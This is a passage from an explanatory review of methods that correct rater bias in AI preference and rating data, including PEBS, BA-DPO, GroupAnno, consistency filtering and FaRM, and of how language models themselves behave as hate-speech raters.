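Raj tested PEBS on ratings from 0 to 100 by 1,394 PRISM participants, holding back some of each person's ratings. With one line for everyone, the typical error in predicting the held-back ratings was 25.52 points. Using a separate line for each person, without the fourth step, lowered the error to 23.73. PEBS lowered it to 23.33, which is 8.58% less than with the single line. On a dataset of harm ratings, the reduction was 9.66%.

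Most of the improvement on PRISM came from the offsets, which alone gave a gain of 7.46%. This gain remains even when the reward model's scores are scrambled, so it comes from learning how generously each person rates. The method needs about five ratings per person and did worse than the single line with about three. It also made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants. PEBS moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average, so it could erase real differences if minority raters give fewer ratings. Raj recommends checking those raters separately when their views matter to a decision.

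A developer could not simply correct ratings by demographic group instead. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, education and region. Only gender was reliably related to raters' offsets or slopes, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

PEBS is of little use to a developer who collects comparisons. A rater's offset cancels out when the same person compares two outputs. As long as the slope is positive, the correction can't change which output scores higher. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with or without it. The method is better suited to numerical ratings, such as naturalness scores for speech.

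It also gives each rater only one offset, but an own-group effect depends on the speaker's group. If a rater marks Y speakers down by 10 points and hears them in 5% of clips, the rater's average offset would be half a point. Correcting for it would leave 9.5 points of the penalty in place and overrate every other speaker by half a point. Separate offsets for each speaker group would work better, but each rater would have to rate several clips from every group. The developer would also need clips of known quality to tell a rater's bias from a real difference between recordings.

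Corrections of this kind can't restore information that a rater never perceived. Suppose a rater can't tell real Y voices from clones and gives both an average of 40. Adding 20 points moves both averages to 60, and doubling every rating moves both to 80, so d′ stays at zero. A d′ of 1.06 for Y speakers would also stay the same, because adding points changes neither the gap between the averages nor the random variation in the ratings, and doubling the ratings doubles both.

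If raters perceive only part of a difference, a developer can correct the pool's result by scaling it up. In the 80/20 example, multiplying the learned gap of 0.59 by 1.7 would restore the true gap of 1. But the developer can't work out that factor from the labels alone, and would again need items with known answers. Raters who notice half of a gap of 1 would also have to supply about 3.3 times as many labels as raters who notice all of it to estimate the gap with the same precision.

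### Estimating a bias during training

Comparisons need a different correction, because what matters there is a leaning towards one of the two outputs. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add such a leaning to direct preference optimisation. The developer first declares an attribute that should not affect the choice, such as a name that signals the writer's gender. The method then models the chance that rater k prefers answer A to answer B as:

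P = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ_k · [δ(A) − δ(B)])

Here δ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it, and θ_k is the rater's bias towards the attribute. Training estimates θ_k and the language model together. Suppose the model treats two answers as equally good, only one of them has the attribute, and the rater's bias is 1. If the rater prefers the answer with the attribute, the label changes the model about half as much as in ordinary training, but if the rater prefers the other answer, it changes the model about one and a half times as much, because the rater chose against the bias.

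The researchers knew of no public preference dataset with identified raters and answers that signal gender or race, so they made one. They signed each answer with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or White people. Sixty simulated raters chose between answers, with an average bias of about 1.0 log-odds towards women's names and towards names associated with Black people. Before training, the language models used the favoured names about half the time. Ordinary training raised this to 96–99%. BA-DPO kept it at 49–61%, removing 81–95% of the shift. An automated judge found no loss of quality.

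This was a favourable test, since the simulated raters followed the exact formula that BA-DPO assumes. Ferrara and colleagues also used comparisons by 227 real raters and treated a preference for longer answers as the bias. Ordinary training made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so it isn't known how much of the increase BA-DPO should have removed.

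The labels can show how raters' biases differ, but not how biased the raters are overall. Suppose group A prefers its own style by 0.3 log-odds and group B prefers its own by the same amount. The labels show a difference of 0.6 between the groups, but they fit equally well if group A is unbiased, its style really is better by 0.3, and group B has a bias of 0.6. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no number of votes can distinguish these cases. By default, their method keeps an attribute, such as a style, as common as it was in the starting model, which preserves any bias that model already had. The developer can choose a different target.

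If both answers have the attribute, the bias term cancels and BA-DPO is the same as ordinary training. It could therefore reduce a preference for X speakers over Y speakers, but it would not help a rater tell a good recording of a Y speaker from a bad one. It also can't distinguish favouritism from a defensible standard. The researchers suggest involving the people affected in choosing the attribute.

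The developer can apply the correction without knowing any rater's group. A version that estimates a single bias for the whole pool removed about as much bias as the version that estimates one for each rater. The individual estimates were accurate in the simulation and might help identify biased raters. Ferrara and colleagues advise developers to treat these estimates as personal data.

### Weighting and filtering raters

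When some raters are less sensitive to a difference, the raters who can perceive it should get more weight. GroupAnno, a method Liu and colleagues built for this in 2021, estimates the true labels together with two accuracy rates for each rater, one for positive items and one for negative items. It bases its first guess about these rates on the rater's demographic groups, which helps when a rater has labelled only a few items.

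The invented voice figures illustrate the effect of such weighting. A "fake" rating from a member of the speaker's group multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 4 (0.80/0.20), while one from an outsider multiplies them by about 2.1 (0.75/0.35). If two outsiders call a clip fake and one member of the speaker's group calls it real, a majority vote rejects it, but the weighted evidence is almost even, with odds of about 1.15 to 1 that the clip is fake.

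GroupAnno would need changes to do this. It uses a single accuracy estimate per rater for all material, so a developer would have to estimate each rater's accuracy separately for each target group. It also starts from the majority's labels, so an error that most raters share would distort its estimates. Starting from a set of clips with known answers would work better.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a similar method for preference labels. The method estimates each rater's reliability and prioritizes comparisons on which raters agree. This should reduce random noise, but it has the same weakness when most raters share an error.

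Ghafouri and colleagues judge raters by how consistently each person rates similar prompts. They looked for cases where the same person gave very similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

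As mentioned earlier, removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the verdicts on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this difference as the effect of filtering, but if the halves were the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. Some of the gap may also come from the scale, because a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

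Demographic characteristics explained little or none of the raters' inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters would not obviously remove more of one group than another, and it wouldn't correct a difference between groups. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks miss people who apply an unusual interpretation consistently. They also say that filtering has not been tested as a way to improve reward models.

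The check would be more useful here if a developer repeated some items from each target group. Raters who were consistent about their own group but erratic about another would probably have lower sensitivity to the second group. Repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of labelling.

### Changing the data or the training penalty

A developer can also keep the same raters and change what the reward model learns. Cai and colleagues suggest counteracting a bias by choosing the mix of training pairs. When they tuned video generators with reward models trained on labels that always favoured one gender, the generators changed how often they showed men and women.

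Compared with CLIP, the labels favouring men moved the score for men minus the score for women by 1.60, while the labels favouring women moved it by 0.67. Balanced data may therefore not produce a balanced reward model, so a developer would have to measure the result and adjust. Rebalancing also needs pairs of pictures with known attributes, and the pictures in each pair should otherwise be equally good. It can remove a bias towards one gender, but it adds no information about which pictures of either gender are better.

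Li and colleagues, who compared reward models with PRISM participants' choices, built a penalty into training instead. Their method, FaRM, starts with a finished reward model and pairs of answers that GPT-4o wrote as members of different groups. It adjusts the model to minimise:

(1 − λ) · average of [r(answer 1) − r(answer 2)]² + λ · (change in the model's parameters)²

The first part pushes the two groups' answers towards the same score, and the second keeps the model close to its original state. The developer sets the balance between the two parts with λ. In tests on two reward models, the average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in one and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other.

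Li and colleagues report that the models lost about 8% of their general ability. But the stronger model's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 81.8% on ordinary chat and from 94.5% to 86.1% on reasoning, so its error rate more than doubled on both. Some of the fairness gain may come from this loss of accuracy, because a reward model that chose at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. The researchers also picked the value of λ that did best on the test data, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

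Equal scores are a reasonable goal for two sincere opinions on a controversial question, but not if one answer is false. FaRM also depends on how GPT-4o portrays each group, and Li and colleagues note that privacy or cost may rule out pairs labelled by real group membership. Like rebalancing, the penalty targets favouritism between groups and doesn't help a reward model that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones about the same group.

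### Replacing human raters

AI raters cost far less than people, and in the study of social media posts they identified authors' emotions better than either group of human raters. But they may have their own biases about target groups. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 5,990 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They analyzed the ratings with a Rasch model, the kind used earlier to show that Black raters rated attacks on Black people more severely.

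On a smaller set of comments that many people had rated, all nine models labeled comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did. The researchers tested whether this tendency varied across 14 targeted groups. In 82 of the 126 model-group combinations, the result differed significantly from what the model's overall tendency would predict.

- All nine models needed less to see hate in comments about Muslims.
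- Most needed more to see it in comments about gay people.
- For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to need more and the less capable ones less.

Sachdeva and Boudol measured these differences against scores derived from human ratings, so their results show that AI and human raters treat some groups differently, but not which raters are right. If the human raters had underestimated attacks on Muslims, for example, the models' lower threshold would correct for that. With thousands of comments, even small differences can be statistically significant.

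A language model has no demographic group, so these are not own-group biases. But a reward model trained on the ratings would still learn a different threshold for each target group, as it would from a group-linked bias in people. Combining several AI raters could help with comments about Black people, where the models leaned in different directions, but it would not remove the leaning they all share on comments about Muslims.

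The form of the task also affects some AI raters. When the researchers reversed the order of the ten questions about each comment, four of the nine models rated the comments as significantly less hateful. For the most affected model, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings fell by nearly half. A developer can easily find such problems by running the same items again, which is much harder to do with people.

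Lai and colleagues suggest that models may resemble some human raters more than others. When they built their "ghost annotator" from three of their datasets, it was closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Despite the weaknesses described earlier, that result is a reason to compare AI raters with several groups of people before relying on them. The comparison requires human raters from each group, but far fewer than labelling a whole dataset would.
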